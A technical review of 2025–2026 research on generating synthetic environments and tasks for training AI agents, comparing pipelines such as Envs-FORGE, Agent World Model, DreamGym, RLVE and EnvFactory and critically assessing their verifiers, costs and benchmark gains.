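| Instruction | Exact file locations and output format | Read `/app/orders.csv`, remove duplicate orders and write the total to `/app/report.json` |
| Files | A container setup and input data | An Ubuntu system with a list of orders, some repeated |
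| Reference solution | A script that completes the task | Keep the first row for each order number and add the amounts |
| Tests | Checks on the output | The report exists and gives the right total |
| Limits | Time, processor and memory limits | 30 minutes, one processor and 2 GB of memory |

Each agent reads a record of the earlier stages, which helps keep the parts consistent but can also spread a hidden assumption. Suppose the task is to total the orders in a file that lists order 1 at €20, order 2 at €30 and order 2 again at €35. Keeping the first version of order 2 gives €50, but another solver might reasonably treat the second version as a correction and report €55. The instruction doesn't say which version to use, but the tests require €50 because their author had read the reference solution.

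Peng and colleagues try to prevent this with a routine for writing each test. The agent drafts a check, then considers whether an empty or made-up answer would pass and whether a correct solution that works differently would fail. The prompt calls this "mental iteration", so the agent imagines these attempts instead of running them. The only check Peng and colleagues describe between stages is that the expected files exist.

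### What training on these tasks achieved

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on 11,255 rollouts they collected from MiniMax models. The table compares the 32B version with two models trained on larger sets that draw on existing repositories. Scores are the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Training rollouts | Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench Pro |
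|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, untrained | – | 12.2 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| LiteCoder-Terminal | 11,255 | 29.1 | 18.5 | 34.0 |
| TerminalTraj | 50,700 | 33.4 | 23.9 | 30.5 |
| Nemotron-Terminal | 490,500 | 27.8 | 21.4 | 37.0 |

LiteCoder-Terminal did well for its size, although the two larger datasets led to better scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The three projects differ in other ways besides the source of their tasks, so the table doesn't show which source is better. Training on terminal tasks also helped a 30B model repair repositories, raising its SWE-bench score from 5.8% to 13.0%.

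These results provide little evidence about the generated tests, because a language model selected the rollouts for good habits, such as changing approach after an error, not for passing the tests. To try out the tests, Peng and colleagues had the fine-tuned 4B model attempt each of 602 environments twice. When the two attempts scored differently, they trained the model to prefer the one that passed more checks.

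This raised the model's score from 4.8% to 6.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 21.5% to 23.0% on Terminal-Bench Pro, but its score on Terminal-Bench 1.0 fell slightly. These gains are too small to support Peng and colleagues' conclusion that the verifiers are trustworthy. The 1.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is smaller than the 1.8-point margin they give for the starting score.

### Rewriting a whole task

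*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 100 finished terminal tasks, measures the solver's pass rate on each, and then has a model rewrite them to suit the solver. The model can make a task harder, make it easier, or change it while keeping the difficulty about the same. Each kind of rewrite can use the same skills or move to related ones, which gives six options.

The system assumes that a harder version lowers the pass rate by 25 percentage points and an easier one raises it by 25. If the skills change, it assumes a shift of about 16 points in either direction instead. It then favours the option with a predicted pass rate closest to 50%.

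In one case, the solver always succeeded at merging customer records from three files. The harder version specifies the order of the rows, how to write missing values and how to handle commas inside a field. If only the instruction changed, the reference solution would not follow the new rules and the tests would not check them, so the model rewrites the instruction, data, solution, tests and container together.

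### The reference-solution test

Envs-FORGE admits a task only if its reference solution earns the full reward. The system builds the container, runs the solution and then runs the generated tests. If a program is missing, a test checks the wrong folder, or the tests expect a different total from the one the solution produces, the reward is 0 and the task is left out of training. DeepSeek and SkillSynth also ran their reference solutions, while Terminal-World skipped this step.

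According to Wu and colleagues, this check certifies "internal task consistency". The shop task would pass it because the solution and the tests both give €50. The check also doesn't show that the tests would reject a wrong answer. Self-play SWE-RL goes further on this point by requiring the tests to pass on the original code and fail on the broken code.

Running the reference solution also doesn't measure difficulty. One seed task was to repair several damaged records of chess games and solve puzzles. Wu and colleagues' summary of the rewritten task identifies the single illegal move, a king moving to the nonexistent square f9, and gives the correction, f1. The system predicted that the pass rate would stay at 53%, but a task that reveals its answer is probably much easier.

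The seeds seem to have been poorly matched to the solver. The system scores each rewrite from 0 to 1 by how close its predicted pass rate is to 50%, and the 100 chosen rewrites averaged about 0.50. A rewrite of a seed that the solver always or never completes can score at most 0.46, while a rewrite of a seed with a pass rate between 25% and 75% can score close to 1. Most seeds were therefore probably so easy or so hard for the solver that even their best available rewrites were expected to miss the 50% target by a wide margin.

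### Yield, cost and gains

Wu and colleagues compared Envs-FORGE with three standard prompting methods that apply the same kind of rewrite to every seed. Each method had to produce 100 accepted tasks. The researchers then trained a 35B Qwen 3.5 model on each set with GRPO.

| Method | Attempts per accepted task | tb-core | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 40.0 | 23.0 | 73.4 |
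| Close variant of the seed | 2.26 | 43.2 | 24.1 | 74.6 |
| New task in the same field | 1.90 | 45.6 | 27.3 | 75.2 |
| Deeper or broader version | 2.07 | 46.8 | 25.6 | 75.8 |
| Envs-FORGE | 2.91 | 49.2 | 29.4 | 77.1 |

Envs-FORGE scored highest on all three benchmarks, but the best standard method on each achieved about two thirds to three quarters of its gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on generated tasks at all, and less from choosing a rewrite for each seed. Wu and colleagues did not train a model on the original 100 seeds, so the results don't show whether rewriting the tasks was better than using them unchanged.

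Envs-FORGE reportedly used 28,811 tokens per accepted task, compared with 22,723 to 25,177 for the other methods. The Envs-FORGE figure may be too high, because its listed prompt and output tokens add up to exactly 400,000 fewer than the reported total. Their sum would give about 24,800 tokens per task.

### Human tests and a generator's habits

Tasks made from repositories inherit the faults of human-written tests. Tests in open-source projects are often too strict for verifying tasks because developers wrote them to check one particular change. For example, one SWE-bench Verified task is to make a program show type hints in its diagrams, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench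 Pro tasks are broken, and retracts the company's earlier advice to use that benchmark instead of SWE-bench Verified.

Self-play SWE-RL avoids some of these problems by showing the solver the tests, including any names they require. But if the maintainers never tested a feature, the proposer can't turn a bug in that feature into a valid task, and if they tested it only lightly, the solver can earn full reward for an incomplete repair.

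Terminal generators can cover work that has no existing tests, but their tasks reflect a model's assumptions about command-line work. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks inherit the generator's biases. The rollouts use more than 720 different Linux commands, so the tasks are not narrow in that sense, but the pipeline's instructions steer them towards reading one file and writing another because the result is easy to check.

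Envs-FORGE has the same tendency when it makes tasks easier. One seed required the solver to install a continuously running service, manage its logs and monitor its health. The solver never succeeded, so the system replaced the live service with a file of recorded events to analyse. The new task still teaches log analysis, but the solver no longer has to install the service or keep it running.

A stronger generator might write more realistic terminal tasks and clearer instructions. It could also add tests to repositories that lack them, but the verifiers for tasks built from those repositories would then contain the generator's mistakes.

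## Agent World Model and simulated applications

Agent World Model, which Wang, Xu and colleagues describe in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a language model write simplified copies of whole applications, such as the software behind a shop, a bank or a booking service. The code for the real applications is usually private, unlike the open-source projects in which a generator can plant bugs, and a laboratory can't let a half-trained model place thousands of real orders. In February 2026 the pipeline used OpenAI's GPT-5 to produce 1,000 applications with 10,000 tasks.

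### From a website's name to an application

GPT-5 expanded the names of 100 popular websites, the only seeds, into 1,000 scenarios, each describing an application. Filters removed near-duplicates. They also removed sites that mainly offer content, such as news, because a model can invent a plausible customer order but not a useful archive of articles.

One scenario is a music service based on Spotify. The pipeline writes its parts in this order:

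| Stage | What the model writes | In the music service |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A description of the application | Users manage playlists and a library, but there is no audio |
| Tasks | Ten requests that include all the necessary details | Find "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and save it to the existing playlist "Driving Vibes" |
| Database | Tables and sample records | Tables of artists, tracks and playlists, and one that links tracks to playlists |
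| Tools | A specification, then Python code | 45 tools, such as searching for artists or creating a playlist, in about 2,400 lines |
| Verification | One function per task | A check for whether the song is newly in the playlist |

The tasks come before the software because they serve as its requirements. To support the task above, the sample records must already include the song and a playlist called "Driving Vibes". This order helps make every task possible, but it also limits the application to what ten tasks need. SynthAPI, a newer pipeline described in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), writes the applications first and bases tasks on what they can do.

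### Why the database matters

When the agent saves the song, a tool writes a database row that links the song to the playlist. Any tool that lists the playlist reads the same row, so the song can't disappear ten steps later. The database can also enforce rules, such as rejecting a second playlist with the same name.

Each rollout gets its own copy of the database, so an agent's actions in one rollout don't affect the others. The system restores the original afterwards.

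The verification function compares the database before and after the rollout. It finds the playlist "Driving Vibes" in both versions, lists its tracks, and reports whether "Blinding Lights" is new. An agent that only claims to have saved the song fails this check. But the function checks only this playlist, so it would not detect that the agent had also deleted another.

A database makes an application consistent but not necessarily correct. In the published code for the music service, one tool is described as returning every playlist that the user owns or that others have shared with the user. Its query returns only the playlists the user owns, so an agent would get the same incomplete list every time.

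### Repairs, bugs and cost

The pipeline runs each part it generates. If a part fails, GPT-5 receives a summary of the error and tries again, up to five times. On the first attempt, 88.3% of the database designs, 88.2% of the sample data and 86.8% of the application code worked. When the code failed, one more attempt was usually enough.

These figures include only failures that appear when the code starts. An application passes if its server runs and can list its tools, and the two database stages pass even if almost 10% of the tables or records fail. When GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 finished applications, it found bugs in 74 of them and judged that 14% of the tasks were blocked. About 4% of rollouts hit an environment error during training.

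Wang and colleagues traced 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as missing values. Their prompt probably contributed, because it prohibited error handling and any validation beyond data types.

The reported cost is $57.09 per 100 samples, or about 57 cents per environment. The amount for verification looks too low to cover ten functions per environment. If it covers only one function, the total is closer to 77 cents. Either figure is far below the hundreds of dollars or more that a single hand-built task usually costs.

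### How a rollout earns its reward

GPT-5 reads the verification function's output and the transcript of the rollout, then chooses one of four verdicts, which determines the reward. A completed task earns 1, a partly completed task earns 0.1, and an agent error or environment error earns 0. A badly formed tool call ends the rollout immediately with a reward of −1.

Using code and a judge together can correct errors that either would make alone. In one rollout, the agent tried to create a routine, and the database looked the same before and after. Code alone would have recorded a failure, but the transcript showed that the task was complete. In another, the agent accidentally created a duplicate event and added a session to it. The transcript looked fine because every tool call succeeded, but the database showed that the intended event hadn't changed.

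Using both code and the judge also led to better training. The 8B model scored 65.9 on a function-calling benchmark with both, 60.0 with code alone and 55.5 with the judge alone. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict all five times on 91% of rollouts, though those verdicts could still be wrong.

A rollout judged an "environment error" earns a reward of 0, the same as one that fails through the agent's own mistakes. GRPO therefore makes the actions in the blocked rollout less likely if other attempts at the task succeed.

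### Results on held-out tests

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 3,315 tasks from 526 of the applications, for up to 96 steps. They tested the models on BFCLv3 (function calling), τ²-bench (customer service conversations) and MCP-Universe, which uses real services for tasks such as navigation and financial analysis. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of offering tools to a model. For comparison, they also trained models on the same tasks and tools but had GPT-5 make up each tool's response instead of running code.

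| Model | Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 54.9 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| 4B | GPT-5 as simulator | 55.5 | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| 4B | Agent World Model | 64.5 | 22.6 | 6.7 |
| 8B | None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| 8B | GPT-5 as simulator | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| 8B | Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| 14B | None | 61.3 | 36.7 | 8.4 |
| 14B | GPT-5 as simulator | 67.7 | 31.4 | 10.6 |
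| 14B | Agent World Model | 70.2 | 39.0 | 12.3 |

Agent World Model outperformed the simulator in all nine comparisons. EnvScaler, a similar code-based system, did better on τ²-bench but worse on the other two benchmarks.

The large gains on BFCLv3 come mostly from short tasks. The 8B model gained 26.7 points on the tasks that need the fewest tool calls and only 1.1 on those that need the most, even though the environments were designed to teach long sequences of actions. Some of the improvement may also come from familiarity with the format, because every model called the benchmarks' tools through the same two commands that Agent World Model uses in training, and the untrained models had never practised with them.

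Results on MCP-Universe are the best evidence that the training transfers to real services. The percentages imply that the test had 179 tasks and that the 8B model went from 12 successes to 20, the 14B model went from 15 to 22, and the 4B model gained one. Much of the 8B model's improvement was in financial analysis, and it got no better at web search, which the generated applications don't cover. Practice with invented records therefore helped with some real services, but the best of these models still failed almost 90% of the tasks.

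### Applications acted out in text

DreamGym, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), uses a language model instead of application code to simulate environments. If the agent clicks a product in a shop, the model writes a description of the page that would appear next. To keep the simulation consistent, the model is given the task, everything that has happened so far and several similar moments from earlier rollouts. It reasons about the effect of the action before it writes the next page, and at the end it determines whether the agent has succeeded.

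The simulator is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on recorded interactions with the real environment. It also generates new tasks by varying those that the agent completes only some of the time.

Chen and colleagues tested agents in the original environments: WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebArena-Lite (copies of websites). The table shows the results for an 8B Llama agent trained with GRPO.

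| Training | Agent's steps in the real environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| DreamGym | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

The figure of zero is slightly misleading, because the simulator was trained on thousands of real steps. The result is still impressive for an agent that had never interacted with the real environment.

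Across three models and two training algorithms, training only in DreamGym always did worse than training in the real environment on ALFWorld and always did better on WebArena-Lite. WebArena-Lite is hard to reset and slow to run, which makes real training a weak baseline there. Chen and colleagues write that success rates on WebArena-Lite exceeded 30%, but their table gives 9.1% to 14.5%. The 30% figure is consistent with the relative improvement over the alternatives.

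DreamGym may be more practical as preparation for training in real environments. On WebShop and ALFWorld, training with DreamGym and then for 5,000 real steps beat training for 80,000 real steps in nine of twelve comparisons.

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes a system that relies even more heavily on simulation. A single 8B model writes the tasks, simulates both the user and the tools, and judges the outcome.

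### When simulators disagree

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used text simulation in *OccuBench* to evaluate agents instead of training them. They argue that it can cover work for which no public practice software exists, such as emergency triage, customs processing and nuclear reactor monitoring, because language models contain rough knowledge of how this work is done. Each environment needs only a set of rules, a list of tools, a starting state and an explanation of that state. *OccuBench*, published in April 2026, has 382 tasks across 100 professional scenarios.

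Its results depend heavily on which model simulates the environment. Eight agents completed an average of 67.9% of the tasks when Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator and 63.4% when Qwen 3.5 Plus was. The average was only 29.3% with GPT-5.2 as the simulator, although GPT-5.2 was the best of the agents. Gemini had also been the simulator when the researchers checked that the tasks were solvable, which gives it some advantage but doesn't explain why the average with Qwen was nearly as high.

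Hu and colleagues give three examples of GPT-5.2's faults:

- In a hospital, the agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2 invented two extra empty rooms, and the agent used one of them.
- On a support desk, the agent had to find a database specialist. GPT-5.2 left the right person off the list.
- In a shop, the agent had to authorize a return. GPT-5.2 refused because the return period had expired, which the task didn't intend.

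Hu and colleagues' transcripts don't clearly support their view that the simulator alone was at fault. The hospital agent ignored an instruction to use the vacated room. The support agent asked only for staff at Tier 3 or above, so the simulator was right to leave out the missing specialist, who was at Tier 2. The shop's order record did specify a 30-day return period, and the delivery date was in 2023. Part of the difference may be that GPT-5.2 simulates more literally than Gemini and so exposes gaps in the specification that Gemini passes over.

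The rankings varied less than the scores. Gemini and Qwen agreed on the better agent in 24 of 28 pairs. A text simulator is therefore more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often one would succeed at work. Hu and colleagues add that their simulators capture the logic of a field but not its actual data, so tasks that need exact figures also require tests in a real environment.

### Code or text

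In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text-based world models, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend code when fixed rules determine what happens next, and a language model when the outcome depends on broad knowledge of the world. By that rule, code suits a playlist or a stock count, and a language model suits a conversation with an angry customer.

Small errors add up when a model simulates the environment. The survey cites simulators that predict a single step with about 99% accuracy in simple text worlds. If errors were independent, such a simulator would complete 20 steps without a mistake about 82% of the time. Code can be wrong too, but it repeats the same error each time, so the error is easier to find and fix.

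Agent World Model's nine wins over simulation support using code for ordinary applications. They are weaker evidence about text simulators in general, because the simulator was GPT-5, which did not have DreamGym's training on real interactions. OccuBench's results with GPT-5.2, a model from the same family, also suggest that GPT-5 may have been a weak choice of simulator.

### Tasks that only look difficult

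A consistent application can still come with tasks that teach a strong model very little. In *AutoGym* (September 2026), Amazon researchers Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin argue that when a model writes a task in a single pass, the difficulty is often "largely cosmetic". The request sounds complicated, but a model of similar ability can solve it. Their system plans the solution before it writes the request.

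They compared several sets of office tasks that used the same seven tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each task eight times. A task counted as hard if its average score was below 0.3 and easy if it was at least 0.8.

| Task set | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
| Agent World Model | 4% | 6% | 90% |
| AutoGym, lower settings | 10% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
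| AutoGym, higher settings | 39% | 10% | 51% |

Agent World Model's tasks were by far the easiest, even after reviewers rejected 83 of the original 300 for faulty verifiers or inconsistent environments. But these tasks came with only seven tools and may have been simpler than the published ones, which come with about 35. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, solved 62.6% of the published tasks.

AutoGym starts with a blueprint that specifies the steps to the answer, the data they require, some misleading data, and how to check the result. It then builds the environment and calculates the answer from the finished data.

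One example task is simply worded but hard because of the work it involves. A purchasing manager asks whether the company's Asia-Pacific suppliers are "hitting the mark" this quarter. The blueprint requires the agent to find 96 deliveries of metal parts, of which 78 were on time, and compare the on-time rate of 81.25% with the required 90%. The 90% target is not in the request and appears only in a table of policies, which also contains an 85% target for a different measure. The delivery records span two pages, so an agent that stops after the first will miscalculate the rate.

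Withholding information can also make a request ambiguous. The manager buys only metal parts, but the agents were given only the request and the environment, and neither of the example's two tables is described as containing the manager's role. An agent could therefore reasonably include every Asia-Pacific supplier and fail.

Much of the initial difficulty came from faults. At the higher settings, about 200 of the 350 original tasks (57%) were hard for Opus. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained, of which about 109 were hard. Noronha and colleagues also had people inspect every task they kept.

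The lower settings may be better for training Opus, because they produced more than three times as many medium tasks. Noronha and colleagues ran only one training experiment, on 600 instruction-following tasks, and report no held-out test. An 8B model's reward rose over 500 steps, but a flawed verifier could also have caused the rise.

### What a simulated application leaves out

Agent World Model builds each application for one user who has already logged in. Nothing in a generated shop changes unless the agent changes it, whereas in a real shop another customer may buy the last item while the agent is still comparing prices. The agent also gets no practice with permissions, and Wang and colleagues warn that it could learn to access data without authorization.

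The data is small and tidy. An average application has 129 records in 18.5 tables, or about seven per table. A real music catalogue might list "Blinding Lights" as a single, an album track and several remixes, and the agent would have to decide which one the user meant. OccuBench suggests that agents would complete fewer tasks with messier data. The average completion rate of nine agents fell from 67.5% to 62.6% when its simulator returned visible errors, and to 53.4% when it silently left out fields or shortened lists.

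Real services also behave in undocumented ways. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a bug report about a server for NetBox, a network management program, in which a filter with a misleading description silently returned every record. A generator working from that description would probably write a filter that works. Generated code also behaves unexpectedly, as with the missing shared playlists, but an agent trained on it learns the quirks of GPT-5's code rather than those of any real service.

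A refund in a generated shop has no lasting consequences, because it only changes a database row that the system soon restores. An agent that gives up and one that cancels the wrong customer's order can both earn 0, in which case the reward penalizes both mistakes equally.

Training on live services would restore some of what is missing, but their data changes, they go offline and they limit repeated requests. As a compromise, *Firefly* (2026) uses a simulator that bases its responses on recorded outputs from real services. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) converts real MCP servers into Python functions, and *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) combines live web search with coded and simulated tools.

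Training on real responses doesn't by itself make an agent robust, however. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced a simulated distance calculator with the live driving-distance service of Amap, a Chinese mapping company, in both training and testing. The retrained models had the same kinds of trouble with errors, empty results and altered values as the models trained on the simulated tool.

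## Agent-World, RLVE and the effect of adding environments

Agent World Model could write another thousand applications for well under $1,000, but they might not teach a model anything new. Several groups have tested this by training the same model on progressively larger sets of environments. Most found that adding environments helped, but by less and less. One found that it eventually made the model worse.

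### Puzzles that get harder as the model improves

The most controlled of these experiments used hand-built environments. *RLVE* (November 2025) describes 400 of them, each a program that generates one kind of puzzle and scores the answers. Many are adapted from programming competitions, where competitors write code to find the answer, but here the model has to work it out in text.

One program creates integration problems by generating a function and differentiating it. The model must then find a function with that derivative. The program checks the answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original derivative, so it never has to integrate.

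Each environment has a difficulty level that starts at 0. In the sorting environment, a list at level d has roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers, which is three at level 0 and about eight at level 10. Once the model has made at least 128 attempts at the highest level it has reached, RLVE adds a level if at least 90% were correct. Training problems come from the top four levels.

The training signal is strongest at a pass rate of one half, but the model can still learn at the threshold of 90%. It attempts each problem 16 times, and at that rate all 16 attempts succeed only about 19% of the time, so most groups of attempts include a failure to learn from.

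Each environment keeps its own difficulty level because levels aren't comparable across environments. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments, the highest level reached in each ranged from 0 to 12. RLVE also tried drawing problems from levels 0 to 20 in every environment, a range that included all the levels the adaptive version had reached. This consistently gave worse results because many problems were too easy or too hard.

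### From one environment to 256

RLVE tested the effect of adding environments by training four models on each of four sets. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and the training settings were the same.

| Environments | What the set adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplication |
| 4 | Division, sorting and a number game |
| 16 | Twelve more, including shortest paths and logical satisfiability |
| 256 | 240 more, including Sudoku, integration and knapsack problems |

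They then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. All four models, which had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, did better with each larger set of training environments. The scores appear only in a plot, so the size of each gain is unclear.

The multiplication program can always give the model trained on one environment new problems with longer numbers, but solving them mostly means repeating the same steps of multiplying digits, carrying and adding. This gives the model little practice at other skills, such as backtracking when a number tried in a Sudoku grid leads to a contradiction. In ReSyn, spreading a fixed number of puzzles over more environments also helped.

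One weakness of the experiment is that it used only one set of environments of each size, so the content of the sets changed along with their size. For example, a model trained only on Sudoku might have done better than one trained only on multiplication.

Second, judging by their names, some of the 50 test environments closely resemble environments in the largest training set. The test includes "DoubleStackSorting", "CountdownClose" and "SkyscraperPuzzle", while the set of 256 includes "SingleStackSorting", "CountdownEqual" and "SkyscraperSumPuzzle". None of these similar training environments is in the set of 16. Part of the gain from 16 to 256 may therefore come from training on environments very similar to those in the test.

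Results on outside benchmarks suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. RLVE took a 1.5B model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 training problems and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average on six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continued training on the original problems added only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times the compute. The skills therefore transfer, though it's unclear how many of the 400 environments were necessary.

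RLVE also doesn't show that generated environments would work equally well. Its developers tried having leading models write environments, but without human help the questions were often ambiguous and the verifiers could not handle the variety of answers. EvoEnv later had a small model write similar puzzles, with repeated review to catch errors.

### From 0 to 1,978 applications

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested much larger numbers of generated environments. Their 1,978 environments are simulated applications with databases that an agent compiled from the web. The researchers trained models on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or all 1,978 environments and averaged the scores on four test domains. The average rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them.

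That is 20.1 points for 1,978 environments, or about 0.01 points each. Dong and colleagues report marked improvements from 10 to 100 environments and from 100 to 500, then smaller gains per environment. They do not list the averages in between, so the exact gain in each range is unknown. But if the gain per environment was lower after 500 than before, the first 500 environments added more than 5 points and the last 1,478 added less than about 15, and the real split was probably much more uneven.

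About half of the total gain came from one domain, web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. The other three rose by about 13 points on average. One of them, a database test, seems to have only 21 tasks, so its rise from 4.8% to 19.9% amounts to about three more tasks solved. Dong and colleagues ran each evaluation eight times, which reduces random variation but doesn't add tasks to the test.

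The scores for zero environments match those of Qwen3-8B before any Agent-World training, but the full Agent-World recipe includes fine-tuning on 40,000 rollouts from a stronger model before reinforcement learning, so some of the rise could come from that fine-tuning. In describing the experiment, Dong and colleagues don't say whether smaller sets of environments also came with fewer rollouts and tasks.

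### The first 20 environments

This problem is easier to see in *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026), whose pipeline also writes simulated applications. The paper reports fine-tuning a 4B model on a larger model's rollouts, varying the number of environments the rollouts came from. Scores on two benchmarks rose most steeply between 0 and 20 environments and more slowly after that.

The smaller sets were subsets of the full data, which had about 9,000 rollouts from 140 environments. A set of 20 environments would have had roughly 1,300 rollouts. Adding environments also added rollouts, so the curve doesn't separate their effects. The first few environments may also have taught the model general habits that almost any set would teach, such as checking a tool's response before calling the next tool.

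In another experiment, the 4B model scored 25.4 on a test of multi-turn function calling before training, about 32 after training on half of the environments, and 34.9 after training on all of them. The first 70 or so environments therefore added about 0.1 points each, and the other 70 added about 0.04 each.

Song and colleagues checked whether the training environments helped only because they resembled the test environments. They compared the half most similar to the test environments with the half least similar, and found little difference. This is good evidence against that explanation, but they measured similarity from descriptions of each environment's topic and tools, and two environments with different descriptions can still require the same steps.

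### Fewer environments, better results

In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported better average results with 85 environments than two other projects did with 191 and 526. Their pipeline bases its applications on real online documentation, tests the code, and rewrites requests to be less explicit, as requests from real users might be. The table gives the change in a model's average score over four benchmarks.

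| Pipeline | Environments | Training tasks | 4B model | 8B model | Gain per environment, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | +1.4 | −0.6 | 0.003 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | +5.5 | +3.5 | 0.029 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | +6.7 | +4.2 | 0.079 |

EnvFactory's lead over EnvScaler is small, and the 8B EnvScaler model did better on multi-turn function calling and customer service. Its lead over Agent World Model is larger, but that comparison is less fair because EnvFactory fine-tuned its models on successful rollouts before reinforcement learning and Agent World Model did not.

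Xu and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning alone, which allows a closer comparison with Agent World Model. Their 4B model, trained this way on 85 environments, scored 41.4 on multi-turn function calling and 24.8 on customer service. Agent World Model, with 526 environments, scored 40.8 and 22.4. These results suggest that the smaller set of environments was at least as useful for training.

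The reason is unclear. Xu and colleagues credit careful verification and realistic requests, but when they tested request rewriting on its own, it added only 0.4 to 1.0 points. They also report diminishing returns within their pipeline, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second would help less even if every added environment helped equally.

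### When more environments made a model worse

In August 2026, Zhu, Jin and colleagues reported in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* that adding environments could reduce performance. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that accepts images, on puzzles and games from a pool of 200 environments, including Sudoku, Othello and first-person mazes. They held out 30 environments for testing.

In their first experiment, they kept the total amount of training fixed, and performance fluctuated as the number of environments grew. This could have happened only because the model practiced less in each environment. They therefore ran a second experiment with 256 training samples per environment, so the total grew with the number of environments.

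The success rate on the held-out environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. On familiar environments, it fell from 66.3% with 40 training environments to 42.1% with 160.

The second experiment rules out a lack of practice as the cause of the decline, but longer training could have caused it instead, since long reinforcement learning runs can become unstable. A run with 160 environments used 40,960 samples, compared with 15,360 for 60 environments. Training on the 60 environments for as long would have shown whether length alone caused the decline. The fixed-budget experiment makes that explanation less likely, because performance was erratic there even though the runs were not longer.

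Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to conflict between environments, in which an update that improves the model on one puzzle can make it worse on another. To detect this, they computed the direction in which each environment would change the model's weights and measured the cosine of the angle between each pair. A negative cosine means the two environments would change the weights in partly opposite directions.

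They tested whether images were responsible by making text and image versions of the same six puzzles. They trained a separate model on each puzzle and one model on all six.

| Version | Average of six separate models | One model trained on all six | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.4 | 69.5 | −1.3% |
| Images | 48.4 | 43.2 | −10.7% |

The conflicts were also stronger with images, but almost half of the drop came from one puzzle, a small Sudoku, and the combined model still scored far above the untrained model's 22.1. If these runs all had the same budget, as Zhu and colleagues' general settings specify, the combined model had only a sixth as much practice on each puzzle. Image puzzles may need more practice because the model has to learn to read the picture as well as solve the problem.

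Reading the picture seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Zhu and colleagues gave the untrained model a text description of the puzzle's state, its success rate on single-turn puzzles rose from 13.5% to 31.7%. The difficulty of reading the picture may explain why their results differ from RLVE's. At least nine of the 30 training environments they later selected share names with RLVE puzzles, so the two projects use some of the same underlying problems.

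### Choosing 30 environments out of 200

Zhu and colleagues propose selecting environments by the abilities they exercise. They collected 40 rollouts from each environment, half from the small model and half from Google's Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-5 divided each rollout into steps, such as "identifying the target position", and merged those that described the same ability, producing a list of 72 core abilities.

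The selection method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the environment with the highest value of

gain = new abilities covered − similarity to the closest environment already chosen − strongest conflict with one already chosen.

The method stops when the set covers all 72 abilities, which took 30 environments. In the main comparison, every training run had the same total budget. The table shows results on the held-out environments, with success rates for single-turn puzzles and normalized scores for multi-turn ones.

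| Training environments | 4B, single-turn | 4B, multi-turn | 8B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 170 available | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 at random, balanced by category | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 selected | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |
| 30 selected, with temporary text help | 22.1 | 16.8 | 26.5 | 20.7 |

The selected environments gave better results than the random 30 or the full set, and they also helped a model from a different family. Removing conflict from the formula lowered the 4B scores to 18.5 and 6.8. Choosing environments with dissimilar descriptions gave scores of only 16.3 and 8.3, which suggests that differences in wording are a poor guide to what a model learns from an environment.

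The last row adds a curriculum that gives the model text descriptions, hints and rules, then gradually removes them. This improved results without adding any environments.

Some of the advantage over the full set came from the fixed budget. With 256 samples per environment, the 4B model trained on all 170 environments scored 20.5 on single-turn puzzles, almost the same as with the selected 30, but used 5.7 times as much data. The list of abilities came from all 200 environments, including those used for testing, so the selection used some information about what the test required.

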